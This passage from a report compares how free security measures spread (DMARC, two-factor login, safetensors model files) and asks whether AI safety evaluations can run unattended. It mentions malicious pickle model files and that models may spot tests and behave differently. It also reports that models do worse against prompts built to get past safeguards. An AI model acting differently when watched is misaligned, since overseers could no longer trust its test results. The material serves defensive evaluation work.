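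In October 2023, Google and Yahoo announced that anyone sending 5,000 or more messages a day to their users would need all three measures from 2024. Microsoft joined them in May 2025. A DMARC policy of "none" is enough to comply. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* says that Gmail has enforced its requirements more strictly since November 2025, including by permanently rejecting some messages.

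Adoption rose quickly. A survey of 1.8 million popular domains found valid DMARC records on 523,921 of them (29%) in 2023, according to DMARC Report (2026). EasyDMARC (2026), which ran the survey and sells DMARC services, puts the share at 47.7% in 2025 and 52.1% in 2026. Länge and colleagues cite measurements below 5% before 2019, so even allowing for differences between the samples, DMARC must have been spreading voluntarily for several years before the rules took effect. But its share then rose by about 19 percentage points in roughly two years, and the timing makes the new rules the obvious explanation.

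Google's figures on the mail itself are more impressive. Google reported a 65% drop in unauthenticated messages to Gmail users, or 265 billion fewer in 2024, according to Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. An earlier rule, which required everyone emailing a Gmail address to use some form of authentication, had already cut such messages by 75%, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*.

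However, many owners did only what the rules required. Berezin (2026), in *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, examined the million most popular domains in July 2026 and found DMARC records on 458,467. Only 46.9% of these records had a policy of quarantining or rejecting all forged mail, and that share had fallen slightly over the previous month. The most common record, identical on 58,064 domains, set the policy to "none" and gave no address for reports. Another 32,682 domains had the same record without its final semicolon. These two versions made up about a fifth of all the records, and neither blocks forged mail or alerts the owner to it.

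Berezin's conclusion that the 2024 rules failed to move owners from publishing to enforcement is a little too harsh. About three quarters of DMARC records had a policy of "none" in 2021, according to research that Länge and colleagues cite, and EasyDMARC reports that the number of enforcing domains is still rising. In the Fortune 500, a list of the biggest American companies, 95% have DMARC and more than 80% enforce it. In the Inc. 5000, a list of fast-growing private companies, more than half remain at "none". Smaller companies can publish a record just as easily, but they may have nobody to read the reports and track down forgotten services, such as an accounting service, that send email from their domain.

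This bears out the earlier worry that AI developers who have to publish a test report would run the easiest test the platform accepts.

### Two-factor login for software publishers

Two-factor login, also called two-step login, requires a second proof of identity, often a code from a phone. It matters especially for people who publish software. Modern programs include hundreds of packages by outside authors, and a thief who gets into one author's account can send malicious code to everyone who uses that author's package. Most of the damage falls on strangers, though the author suffers some embarrassment.

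Two-factor login was free and easy to find, but few software publishers used it. In May 2022, GitHub's *Software security starts with the developer* reported that about 16.5% of active users had it turned on at GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. On npm, the main library of JavaScript packages, which GitHub owns, the figure was 6.44%. These are among the most technical users anywhere, and presumably all of them knew that passwords could be stolen.

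GitHub then made two-factor login compulsory in stages. GitHub's *Raising the bar for software security* (2022) reports that by late 2022, npm required it of anyone who maintained a package with more than a million weekly downloads or more than 500 dependent packages. In March 2023, GitHub began requiring it of people who contributed code to the main site, one group at a time. GitHub's *Securing millions of developers through 2FA* (2024) reports that nearly 95% of those who received the requirement in 2023 complied. Two-factor login among all active contributors rose by only 54%, partly because the requirement did not yet cover everyone.

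The Python Package Index (PyPI), the equivalent library for the Python language, took longer. Fiedler (2024) gives the timeline in *2FA Required for PyPI*. PyPI introduced optional two-factor login in 2019. In July 2022 it offered 4,000 free security keys, paid for by Google, to maintainers of the most downloaded 1% of projects, who would have to use two-factor login. It extended the requirement to all users on 1 January 2024.

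Eight months later, just over 140,000 of about 850,000 accounts (16%) had two-factor login, according to PyPI's *Safety & Security Engineer* (2024). Most of the other accounts were probably dormant. Among people who had logged in since January, about 80% had two-factor login, and the rest could not do anything on the site until they enrolled. By the end of 2025, more than 52% of active users had phishing-resistant two-factor login (PyPI, 2025).

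### What the requirement cost

Some maintainers resented being told to do unpaid work that mainly protected companies. OpenSSF, a foundation for the security of open-source software, considered this a legitimate concern, since platforms were asking more and more of volunteers. PyPI acknowledged that some people decided to publish their code elsewhere after the 2022 announcement. The loss of contributors was probably small, but nobody seems to have counted those who left PyPI, and GitHub's figures don't show how many of the 5% who did not comply stopped contributing.

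PyPI (2023) replied that a compromised package endangers individual developers more than companies, which have staff to deal with an attack and often insurance to cover the losses. This is a reasonable argument for protecting hobbyists who use packages, but it is less convincing to a hobbyist who publishes one with twelve downloads. PyPI told such publishers that an attacker needs to compromise only one of the packages a victim has installed, however obscure.

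The requirement also created work for the platforms. People who lose their phone can no longer get into their account, and someone has to verify their identity. PyPI handled 2,221 such account recoveries in 2025. GitHub avoided much of this work by redesigning the process before it imposed the rule. It asked users to check their settings 28 days after enrolling, which helped a quarter of them correct a mistake or replace a lost login method. Support requests about two-factor login fell by a third even as the number of users grew.

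### Cyber Essentials

Britain has tried to spread basic security among firms of every size through Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate launched in 2014. It covers firewalls, secure settings, software updates, control of accounts and protection against malware. The guidance is free, but the basic certificate costs a small firm a few hundred pounds, and the firm has to spend time filling in a questionnaire and fixing any problems it reveals.

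In official surveys in 2024 and 2025, only about one business in eight had heard of the scheme, and far fewer held a certificate. Since October 2014, suppliers have needed a certificate for some central government contracts, especially those that involve personal data. Firms bidding for these contracts have a strong reason to get certified, but a hairdresser or a two-person software company that never works for the government may never learn the scheme exists. Most small firms therefore don't get as far as considering the cost, because they haven't heard of the scheme.

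### Four conditions that might explain the difference

These histories suggest four questions about any free measure. Does the adopter itself benefit? Does the measure work before others adopt it? Can it break something? Does anyone notice if it is missing? The table applies these questions to each case, with web encryption for comparison. DMARC has two rows because publishing a record and enforcing it turned out differently.

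| Measure | Adopter benefits alone? | Works before others adopt? | Can it break something? | Is its absence noticed? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNSSEC | Slightly | No, resolvers must check it | Yes, the domain can become unreachable | Hardly ever | 4% of .com and 60% of .se domains in 2026 |
| DANE for websites | No | No, browsers must support it | Yes | No | Almost no use |
| DMARC record with policy "none" | Slightly, if the owner reads the reports | Yes, since big mail providers already check | No | Yes, for bulk senders since 2024 | 29% of popular domains in 2023, 52% in 2026 |
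| DMARC with enforcement | Partly, fewer forgeries in its name | Yes | Yes, genuine mail can disappear | Rarely | Under half of domains with a record |
| Two-factor login for publishers | Partly, most harm falls on others | Yes | Yes, users can lock themselves out | Only once the site requires it | 16.5% of GitHub users in 2022; nearly 95% of those later required |
| Cyber Essentials | Partly | Yes | Sometimes, when settings change | Only by buyers who ask | Known to about one business in eight |
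| HTTPS with Let's Encrypt | Partly, most harm falls on visitors | Yes | Seldom | Yes, once browsers showed warnings | 95–99% of page visits in Chrome |

A free security measure seems very unlikely to spread if it only works after others have acted, at least on the open web. This dependence is the clearest difference between DANE and Let's Encrypt, which was also free and offered much the same thing without it. But a measure that works immediately can still stall. Two-factor login protected users from the first day, even if nobody else had adopted it, but 94% of npm's users did not use it.

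The condition that best fits the results is whether anyone notices a measure's absence, but it partly restates the pressure view, since GitHub noticed missing two-factor login because it had decided to require it. The two DMARC rows allow a fairer comparison because they concern the same technology, at the same price, with mostly the same owners. Gmail notices a missing record but accepts a weak one, and enforcement can lose genuine mail, unlike a policy of "none". Owners published records but held back from enforcement, as the conditions would predict. We can't tell from this comparison which of the two differences mattered more.

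The four questions don't fully explain DNSSEC adoption. Their answers would be nearly the same for a Swedish domain and an American one, yet the Swedish domain is fourteen times as likely to be signed. The questions leave out what registries and hosting companies do on the owner's behalf, which seems to have mattered more in Sweden than anything in the table.

The cases also aren't a random sample, since most were included because they stalled. Anyone filling in the table already knows how each case turned out, which makes it easy to find answers that fit. Four yes-or-no questions have sixteen possible combinations of answers, so seven rows can't test them properly. A better test would have people rate a few dozen new security measures at launch and compare the ratings with adoption five years later. Until somebody does that, the conditions are a useful checklist but not an established rule.

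### The cost view's reply

One argument that cost is the main obstacle is that the successful requirements all came after compliance took little money or effort. Google waited until certificates were free before making Chrome show a warning on every unencrypted page. Google and Yahoo required a DMARC record that a small business could copy from a website in five minutes. It is hard to imagine them rejecting mail from everyone who had not completed a six-month audit.

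The best evidence comes from PyPI, which explained why it changed its mind. In 2022 it had no plans to extend compulsory two-factor login beyond the top 1% of projects, because it feared the burden on maintainers and on its own volunteers. A year later, it had released Trusted Publishing, a feature that removed some of the extra work from uploading packages, which is what publishers do most often. It also had more confidence in its login system and money to hire a security engineer. PyPI concluded that it could now require two-factor login of every maintainer without overburdening them. Easier compliance evidently helped make the rule possible, although PyPI also mentioned that GitHub's own requirement was getting developers used to two-factor login.

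If free tools matter because they make it reasonable to require something, as this reply holds, then free tools alone may achieve little. npm's experience while its measures were voluntary suggests the same. But the pressure view is also incomplete, because a requirement imposed before the tools were ready would have driven away more people than the few who left PyPI.

The .com registry may soon provide a cleaner test. It can't automate DNSSEC without approval from ICANN, the body that oversees the domain name system, and ICANN had not given it as of February 2026. If ICANN approves, the owners of 161 million domains could get a free measure with most of the effort removed, without being required to use it. A rise in adoption from 4% to anything like Sweden's 60% would be strong evidence that effort was the main obstacle.

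## Safe model files: a measure AI developers did adopt

AI developers have widely adopted one free security measure, although no platform made it compulsory. In September 2022, Hugging Face released safetensors, a format for model files that cannot contain hidden programs. The site still accepts pickle, an older and riskier format, but fewer than one in ten of the popular model repositories (a model's page and files) created there in the year to June 2026 contain any pickle files. To promote safetensors, Hugging Face offered to convert old models, but most owners ignored the offer. It also changed how its software saves new models.

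### How a model file can run code

A developer shares a model by saving it to a file, which other people's software then loads. Most of this software uses Python, whose built-in tool for saving objects is pickle. PyTorch, the most popular library for building models, uses pickle too. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding whatever the developer saved, and Python follows them when it loads the file. The instructions can import and run almost any Python function.

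This makes pickle flexible, but it also lets an attacker add an instruction that has nothing to do with the model. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model file that deletes everything on the user's computer as it loads. Security specialists have warned about pickle since 2011, according to *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025), and researchers have found models on Hugging Face that steal passwords or let an attacker control the computer remotely. In *BC-Breaking Change*, PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki mentions an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance who attacked the training of large models by hiding code in their saved files.

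A safetensors file contains no instructions for the software that loads it to run. The first eight bytes give the length of a header, which lists the name, number type, shape and position of each block of numbers. The rest of the file is the numbers themselves. But the file can't store the model's design, which has to come from a library the user already has.

Hugging Face and two partners paid for an outside security audit of safetensors. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, a joint statement by the three organisations, reports that the auditors found no critical flaw that would let a file run code. They found some missing checks, which the developers added. The statement also promotes the format for its speed, reporting that safetensors files load around 100 times faster on an ordinary processor.

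The format protects the computer that loads the model but does not change the model's behaviour, so a model that gives dangerous answers will still give them after conversion.

### Scanning the old files

Hugging Face also scans pickle files for suspicious instructions and shows the result on the model's page. Scanning is free and automatic. But the scanner has to distinguish harmful instructions from harmless ones, and many legitimate models use functions that an attacker could also use.

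For *DITTO* (2026), Qin, Li and colleagues collected 8,859 recent pickle files that Hugging Face had scanned, of which it had labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". They inspected all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found nothing malicious. They also ran PickleScan, the scanner that Hugging Face uses, on about 700 harmless files, most of which had no scan result on the site. It wrongly flagged 25% of them. Another scanner, Fickling, flagged nearly all the harmless files it could read. A third, ModelScan, flagged only 4% but could not process almost a third of the files. Kellas and colleagues found the opposite problem: the scanners they tested missed known malicious models.

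A user who sees "caution" on a third of files will probably learn to ignore it. Qin and colleagues built a scanner that uses a language model to judge what each file does with the suspicious functions. On their test set of 1,051 files, it caught all the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones, so software may be able to do much of this judging. Safetensors makes the judging unnecessary, because software can check whether a file follows the format without working out what anyone intended. In this respect, the format resembles a web certificate more than a scan does.

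### An offer that most owners ignored

By November 2022, Hugging Face had a free tool that converted old models automatically. A user enters the address of a repository, and the tool loads the PyTorch file, writes the same numbers to a safetensors file and opens a "pull request", a proposed change that the owner can accept, reject or ignore. Anyone can request the conversion of any public model, so owners often received pull requests from strangers.

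Casey and colleagues examined 1,032 repositories that were older than safetensors and had changed in 2024. In these repositories, 418 commits (saved changes) added a safetensors file, and 95.7% of those commits accepted a request from the tool. The researchers also followed the tool's requests across 35,094 repositories. Owners had accepted 13.9% of the requests and left 83.5% open.

The two results are compatible because they describe different groups. Nearly everyone who converted an old model used the tool, but most owners who could have used it did not.

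Casey and colleagues suggest that these owners either did not trust the tool or did not want to use it. Many probably never saw the request or no longer maintained the model. In early 2024 Hugging Face tried making its software request a conversion whenever someone loaded a model without a safetensors file, but *Release v4.39.0* lists both the feature and its withdrawal. Later versions can load the converted file from an open request, so a downloader may get the safer file even if the owner never replies.

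The share of requests accepted rose from 12.7% in 2023 to 30.6% in 2024, but ordinary developers may not have become much more willing to accept them. Requests from Hugging Face's own staff succeeded 93% of the time, whereas 84.3% of those from other people were still open. In the sample of older repositories, 131 conversions happened on one day, 27 March 2024. Casey and colleagues guess that Hugging Face had just released a new version of the tool. A month earlier, the security company HiddenLayer had shown that attackers could hijack the conversion service, because the tool had to load the unsafe files. A few people with access to many repositories could also have converted them together.

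Of the repositories that adopted safetensors, 98.7% also kept their old pickle files. This helps people with older software, but someone can still load the pickle file. An owner who updates only one of the files will also leave users with different versions of the model. Recent versions of Hugging Face's software choose the safetensors file when both are present, which reduces the danger without the owner deleting anything.

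### What developers said about the new format

The owners who discussed the requests mostly worried about breaking their models. Casey and colleagues found 27 requests with at least two comments from people, and the main topic was how to check that the converted file worked. Some developers reported files that crashed on loading and models that performed worse after conversion. One said that a converted model behaved as if it had never been fine-tuned.

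Some owners did not see why they needed safetensors. When one criticised the tool and questioned the format, Hugging Face's developers explained what an attacker could do with a pickle file. Another developer, answering a similar question, said the format was more for faster loading than for security. The researchers also read hundreds of discussions on Stack Overflow and GitHub, where many people asked how to load the files and some compared the security of the two formats.

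These comments come from a tiny minority of owners. The tool had opened more than 43,000 requests, and the owners who never replied may not have been interested enough to have a reason.

### Changing what the software does by default

Hugging Face's transformers library is free software that many developers use to load, fine-tune and save models. Under the plan in the joint statement on the audit, the library would first gain the ability to read safetensors files, and would start saving in the format only once enough users had software that could open them. This avoided the problem that made DANE fail, where each side waited for the other to adopt it first.

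Version 4.30.0 of the library began to prefer safetensors files when loading a model. *Safetensors serialization by default*, a code change dated 31 October 2023, made the library save in that format by default too and became part of version 4.35.0. The release notes, copied in PyUp's *New models*, warned users to watch for missing weights or random results. Users could keep the old format by setting "safe_serialization=False" when saving a model.

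After this change, the letting company's two founders could fine-tune an open model, save it and publish it in the safer format, even if they had never heard of pickle. They didn't have to answer a request or test a converted file.

If the default mattered, more developers should have adopted safetensors without the conversion tool after November 2023. The timeline in Casey and colleagues' study is weak evidence of this, since most of the roughly 18 unassisted commits came after that month. But "most" could mean as few as ten. If there were ten commits in the nine months after November 2023 and eight in the 14 months before, the monthly rate roughly doubled, but numbers this small could easily be due to chance.

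The researchers' sampling method also exaggerates activity in 2024. They included only repositories changed that year, and accepting a conversion counts as a change. A neglected model therefore entered the sample if its owner accepted a request in 2024, but not if the owner had accepted one in 2023 and then left the model alone. The sample is also a poor test of a default for saving, because the owners of old models rarely need to save them again.

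### PyTorch restricts pickle

PyTorch restricted what a pickle file can do when someone opens it. Its restricted loader runs only functions on a short approved list. The loader was an optional setting from late 2022, and PyTorch later began warning users that it would become the default. It became the default in version 2.6 on 29 January 2025, according to PyTorch (2025). This change protects people who download a model even if the publisher does nothing.

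The restriction also blocks some legitimate models. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and 15.4% contained at least one model that the restricted loader would reject. People downloaded these repositories 79.6 million times in a month. The maintainers of flair, a library for analysing text, switched the restriction off in their own code so that their models would keep working. Everyone who loads a model through flair therefore loses the protection, probably without knowing it. Web hosts, by contrast, added a protection for their customers when they turned on HTTPS.

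### Old models and new models

Later counts of model formats seem to contradict each other, partly because they cover different models.

| Source | Models covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kellas and colleagues | All repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, March 2025 | 44.9% contain pickle files; 21% have only pickle |
| Qin and colleagues | Repositories with more than 1,000 downloads a month, created July 2025 to June 2026 | 9.3% contain pickle files |

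The 9.3% should be compared with the 44.9%, since both include repositories that offer pickle alongside another format. The second figure is nearly five times the first, but the studies counted different groups of models. Kellas and colleagues counted existing popular models, including many that were older than safetensors or had kept their old files after conversion, while Qin and colleagues counted only new repositories. The difference therefore does not mean that four fifths of pickle files disappeared in a year. Together the results suggest that most developers have stopped publishing pickle files, while the old ones remain in use.

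The two teams also identified pickle files differently. Kellas and colleagues relied on file extensions, which can be misleading, while Qin and colleagues checked whether suspected files used pickle. That check ruled out only 580 of 10,125 suspected files, so the difference in method can't explain much of the gap.

Repositories with only pickle files still had more than 400 million downloads a month in early 2025, and those with both formats had 1.7 billion. The danger is smaller than the second figure suggests, because up-to-date software would often have picked the safetensors file. The remaining pickle files did not come mainly from amateurs. More than 500 of the popular pickle-only models came from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel, which certainly had the resources to convert them.

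Counts of the whole Hugging Face catalogue are less helpful because they disagree. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* reports that 6.6% of models released with weights use safetensors, and *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) repeats that figure. *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (2025) counts more than 700,000 models that use it. Even if all 1.86 million models in *Anatomy* had come with weights, 6.6% would be only about 123,000. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) mentions "tens of thousands of models". These sources must be counting different things, and none of their figures can safely be used to establish a trend.

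### The offer, the default and the faster loading

The automatic offer seems to have mattered most for old models. In Casey and colleagues' sample, owners accepted about 400 conversions and added the format on their own only about 18 times. Some would eventually have converted their models anyway, but probably not most. Still, owners accepted only about one request in seven, even though the tool had already done the conversion.

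The library default is the most likely reason so few new models contain pickle. It applied whenever a developer saved a model with transformers, whether or not they noticed a message. But other things also changed before Qin and colleagues made their count. PyTorch had restricted pickle, which gave publishers a reason to avoid files that some users could no longer open. Many developers had also started using GGUF, another format without executable instructions, to run language models. A repository without pickle therefore doesn't necessarily use safetensors, and the default may only partly explain why pickle is now rare in new models.

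Faster loading gave developers a reason to accept a measure whose security benefit went mainly to other people. Speed alone can't have been enough, because the owners who ignored the conversion requests could have had the faster files too. It may have mattered more to library maintainers, who had to decide whether a new default was worth the complaints. It probably also discouraged developers from switching back.

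Researchers could separate these causes with public data. Models saved with transformers usually record which version of the library saved them. If pickle files suddenly become rarer between versions 4.34 and 4.35, the default is almost certainly responsible, since neither the speed of the format nor the danger of pickle changed between the two. For the conversion offer, they could compare how many old models that received a request later added the format with how many similar models did so without a request.

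The effect of speed is harder to isolate, but one way is to compare developers of small and large models. A small model loads quickly in either format, while a large one can be slow to load. If developers of small models kept the new default as often as developers of large ones, faster loading was probably not why they kept it.

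## Can safety evaluations run free and unattended?

Free tools can now question a model and grade its answers with little human help, but a person usually still has to choose which risk to test for, decide how many failures are too many, and fix the faults. A safety evaluation depends much more on the model's use than does a check that its file follows the safetensors format, which software can do without knowing what the model is for.

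### The steps of an evaluation

Suppose the letting company's two founders want to know whether their chatbot gives tenants harmful advice. They would work through six steps:

1. They choose a risk. Singapore's voluntary Starter Kit for testing AI applications covers four common ones, according to FutureCIO's *IMDA unveils world's first guidelines for safety testing of LLM-based applications*. These are hallucination (made-up facts), undesirable content, disclosure of private data, and adversarial prompts, which are messages designed to make a model misbehave. Wrong advice about evictions is mostly a matter of hallucination, but the founders have to realise that evictions are where it would do most damage.
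2. They take prompts from an existing set or write their own. Public sets cover general hazards such as hate speech, so the founders would probably need new questions about evictions. A language model can draft them.
3. They run the chatbot on every prompt and save the answers. Free tools automate this almost completely.
4. They grade the answers. A second language model can do this by following written instructions, though somebody should check a sample of its verdicts.
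5. They set a pass mark. Software can apply any mark, but the founders have to pick it.
6. They act on the result by changing the chatbot's instructions, retraining the model or delaying the release.

*Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2026) describes Aymara AI, a commercial tool that automates safety evaluation. The developer writes a safety policy in ordinary English, and the tool generates prompts designed to make a model break it. The developer then submits the model's answers, and an AI grader marks each one as a pass or a fail and explains why. Contreras tested 20 commercial models with 25 prompts for each of ten policies. The models' average scores ranged from 52.4% to 86.2%. On average, they passed 95.7% of the misinformation tests but only 24.3% of those on privacy and impersonation.

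Contreras argues that most development teams lack safety expertise, and designed the tool for them. But writing a policy still takes some expertise. One of the ten policies forbids legal advice without a disclaimer and discourages specific, high-stakes recommendations. A chatbot that told a tenant the wrong notice period and added a disclaimer might pass. To catch that error, the founders would need a policy that requires correct advice and a grader that knows housing law. Contreras also had to write example prompts by hand for three of the policies.

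### Inspect, Petri, AILuminate and Moonshot

In May 2024, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) released Inspect, a free toolkit for running repeatable tests on AI models. A companion collection offers more than 200 ready-made evaluations. By June 2026, more than 240 people had contributed code to Inspect, according to AISI. Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, abandoned its own system after trying Inspect for three months, and the evaluation group METR has built its testing platform on Inspect.

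AISI acknowledges that the toolkit isn't enough for serious evaluation. Researchers also need somewhere safe to run untrusted code, computers to host large models and a way to track calls to model providers. Most teams have built all this from scratch, so the institute has published an *Engineering Playbook* that explains its own methods and links to its code. The letting company could test housing advice without most of this equipment, but a model maker testing whether a model can break into computers would need much more of it.

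Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, also automates the conversation with the model. An "auditor" model invents a situation and talks to the model under test, and a "judge" model scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception or cooperation with harmful requests. Models can often detect from artificial details that they are being tested, and may then behave differently. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes measures to make the tests more realistic and 70 new scenarios. Anthropic's *Donating open-source Petri* says that an add-on to the third version can test a model with the instructions and surrounding software its developer actually uses. Anthropic has handed the project to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, so that people will see its results as neutral.

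AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests models for 12 categories of hazard. Anyone can download 1,200 of its prompts, and MLCommons provides a practice set ten times as large on request. MLCommons keeps the official test private and runs it itself so that developers can't train their models on the questions. Its paper *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* reports a total of 59,624 prompts and 109 models benchmarked. A good safety rating in ordinary use doesn't show that a model will withstand attack. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" safety ratings on AILuminate, but every model tested did worse when the prompts tried to get around its safeguards.

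Singapore's Project Moonshot comes from the AI Verify Foundation, which belongs to the government agency IMDA. The tool combines standard tests with adversarial prompts. In its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, IMDA promises to add the kit's recommended tests to Moonshot over time. These additions would suit application builders because the kit covers finished products as well as models.

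| Tool | What it automates | What it leaves to the developer | Signs of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Running the model, scoring, keeping records | Choosing or writing the test, the pass mark, repairs | Over 240 code contributors; Apollo Research and METR |
| Petri | Inventing conversations, holding them, scoring them | Choosing the behaviour to look for, interpreting scores, repairs | Anthropic and the British institute |
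| AILuminate | Supplying prompts, grading | Hazards outside its 12 categories, repairs | 109 models benchmarked |
| Moonshot | Running standard tests and simulated attacks | Tests for the particular product, the pass mark, repairs | 293 GitHub stars in December 2025 |

The figure for Moonshot comes from Good First Issue's *aiverify-foundation/moonshot*. Stars are bookmarks, and none of these numbers measures how many small developers use the tools. The named users are mostly specialist organisations and governments, and 109 models is very few compared with the roughly 3.2 million on Hugging Face. A free evaluation that a developer has to find, install and understand is like Apache's certificate module, which few administrators turned on.

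### Rerunning tests when something changes

The nearest equivalent to automatic certificate renewal is rerunning an evaluation whenever the model changes. Programmers already do something similar with continuous integration, in which a server runs a set of checks each time someone edits the code and can block the edit if a check fails. *Moonshot CICD* applies this to AI, testing automatically whenever a developer deploys a new model or an update. MLCommons' *AILuminate Global Assurance* (2026) announces a service that would build private benchmarks into developers' work before a release, with practice tests followed by an official test. A platform could also test every upload, much as Hugging Face scans pickle files.

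Some important changes happen without an upload. If the founders rented a hosted model, its provider could update it while their code stayed the same. Housing law could also change, making a correct answer wrong. Website certificates expire on a fixed date whether or not the site has changed, and test results could too. A monthly run would catch some faults that upload-triggered runs would miss, provided that somebody also kept the correct answers up to date.

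Test prompts also become less useful over time. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) quotes an interview with a benchmark maker who thought a prompt was valid only until its writer shared it, because AI companies would soon collect it as training data. He estimated an expiry date for each set of prompts he published. The ACME protocol avoids this problem by generating a new random token for every challenge. Aymara AI and Petri can also produce new prompts, but then the founders can't tell whether a lower score means a worse chatbot or harder questions. They could keep one private set for comparing versions and use new prompts to look for new faults.

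### What 300 prompts cost and what they show

The computing for a small test is cheap. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to Willison's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026). A token is a piece of text, usually a little shorter than a word. The table assumes that the letting company uses two models at these prices, one to answer 300 test questions and one to grade the answers. The text lengths are invented but plausible for short questions with some background material.

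| Task | Input per question | Output per question | Cost of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering | 1,000 tokens | 500 tokens | $10.50 |
| Grading | 1,500 tokens | 200 tokens | $7.50 |
| Total | | | $18.00 |

The founders would actually pay less for the answers, because their chatbot is an open model on their own server. But many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and providers charge for it as output. If both models wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning per question, the bill would rise to $78. Having a founder spend an hour reading the failures, at $60, costs about as much as the extra reasoning.

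These sums are small for one company but large for a free service. One $18 run for every model in the Hugging Face catalogue would cost about $57 million, at least 14 times what Let's Encrypt spends in a year. A cheaper grader would reduce the cost, and many models in the catalogue don't produce text and would need other tests.

Suppose the chatbot passes all 300 questions. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^300. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the founders can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 1%. At a rate just under that limit, a service with a million conversations a day could still fail about 10,000 times a day, and the letting company, with perhaps 200 conversations a day, could give about two tenants bad advice every day.

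More prompts lower the limit, but only in proportion to their number. The founders would need about 30,000 prompts, at $1,800 a run, to show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000. They would need about three million prompts, at $180,000 a run, to show that it is below one in a million.

Even these limits assume that the test questions are a random sample of what tenants ask and that the grader catches every failure. If the grader misses a fifth of failures, the limit after 300 passes rises from 1% to about 1.25%. Testers tend to choose harder questions than real users ask, which would make the true failure rate lower than the test suggests. But tenants will ask about situations that no tester imagined, and the calculation can't account for those.

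Automatic reruns also make the pass mark hard to set. Suppose the founders block any release that fails a single question, and the chatbot's true failure rate is 0.5%. A run of 300 questions will find at least one failure 78% of the time, so the rule would stop most releases. If the founders reran the test with new questions each time, they would have a 72% chance of passing at least once in five tries, for $90 in total and without improving the chatbot. A more lenient pass mark would cause fewer false alarms but miss gradual decline. By the standard formula, reliably detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 questions in each run, though fewer would be enough if both runs used the same questions.

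### What developers disclose about their tests

Model cards are the main public evidence of whether developers test their models. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 11 January 2026. Of these, 99.6% had a card and 75.2% had safety-related fields.

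These figures cover only what the cards mention, and a developer can mention safety without testing it. Chae and colleagues found that many cards warn that a model "may generate harmful content" without explaining how anyone tested it, which failures they saw or what kind of attack made it less safe. The founders could not use such a card to repeat a test or judge whether it applied to tenants. The amount of safety information on a card depended mainly on who made the model, and hardly at all on the number of downloads.

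Many of the 500 models come from large companies such as Google, Meta and Alibaba, so small developers may well disclose less. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reviewed 100 cards for models of many types and sizes. More than 90% covered the model's design, computing needs and performance. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially. The two studies used different samples and definitions, so we can learn little from the gap between 75% and 65%, but both found that safety sections were often too vague to use.

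*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) found similar gaps in what developers report about training. Some developers remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it, but their model cards often omit how much they removed. Researchers therefore struggle to tell why the method worked for some models and failed for others. The review also recommends testing open models after trying to retrain them, which takes more work than running a list of prompts.

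Nobody seems to have measured how often fine-tuners repeat safety tests after changing a model. The closest evidence comes from Mamirov and colleagues, who observed that developers rarely update a model's documentation after major changes to its training, abilities or safeguards. Those developers may still have rerun the tests. But application builders interviewed for *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* found formal tests too burdensome to repeat for small changes, which gives some reason to suspect that fine-tuners skip them too.

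Platforms could at least check the cards automatically. Mamirov and colleagues built a system that searches for a model's public documents and has three language models vote on whether each safety topic is detailed, only mentioned or absent. It assessed 50 models for less than $3. At that rate, checking the whole Hugging Face catalogue would cost less than $200,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of testing the models. But developers could pass such a check by writing a fuller card, just as domain owners met Gmail's requirement with a DMARC policy of "none".

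### Why benchmark makers don't use published benchmarks

The judgement view has support from people who build safety tests for a living. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Li and colleagues interviewed five of them, including four who worked in industry. None used published benchmarks in their own safety evaluations. The four in industry relied on user feedback, records of real conversations, and red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. They kept changing these tests as they learned about new problems.

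Their published benchmarks changed much less. Four of the five had never updated theirs and had no plans to. One had intended to keep improving his but didn't know whether anybody was using it. Another had trouble getting new data. This is a serious weakness in a free tool that runs unattended, because it can keep producing scores long after the questions stop being useful.

The interviewees also said it was hard to agree on the right answers. One built a mental-health benchmark and found that even clinical psychiatrists disagreed about what counted as harm, so he organised training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of grading. Another thought such disagreement was a real feature of safety that a benchmark should include, because people in different places object to different things. Either way, somebody has to decide whose standard an automatic grader will apply.

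Five people recruited through the researchers' contacts and social media can't represent the whole field. The companies that replace public benchmarks with better tests also have staff to do it. The letting company's realistic alternative to a public benchmark may be a few informal questions before each release. But the interviews suggest a cheap way to get better tests. The founders could collect tenants' real questions, with their permission, and add every serious mistake to the next run. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) proposes research on software that would turn a few examples of a new fault into a full evaluation.

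### Can AI agents supply the expertise?

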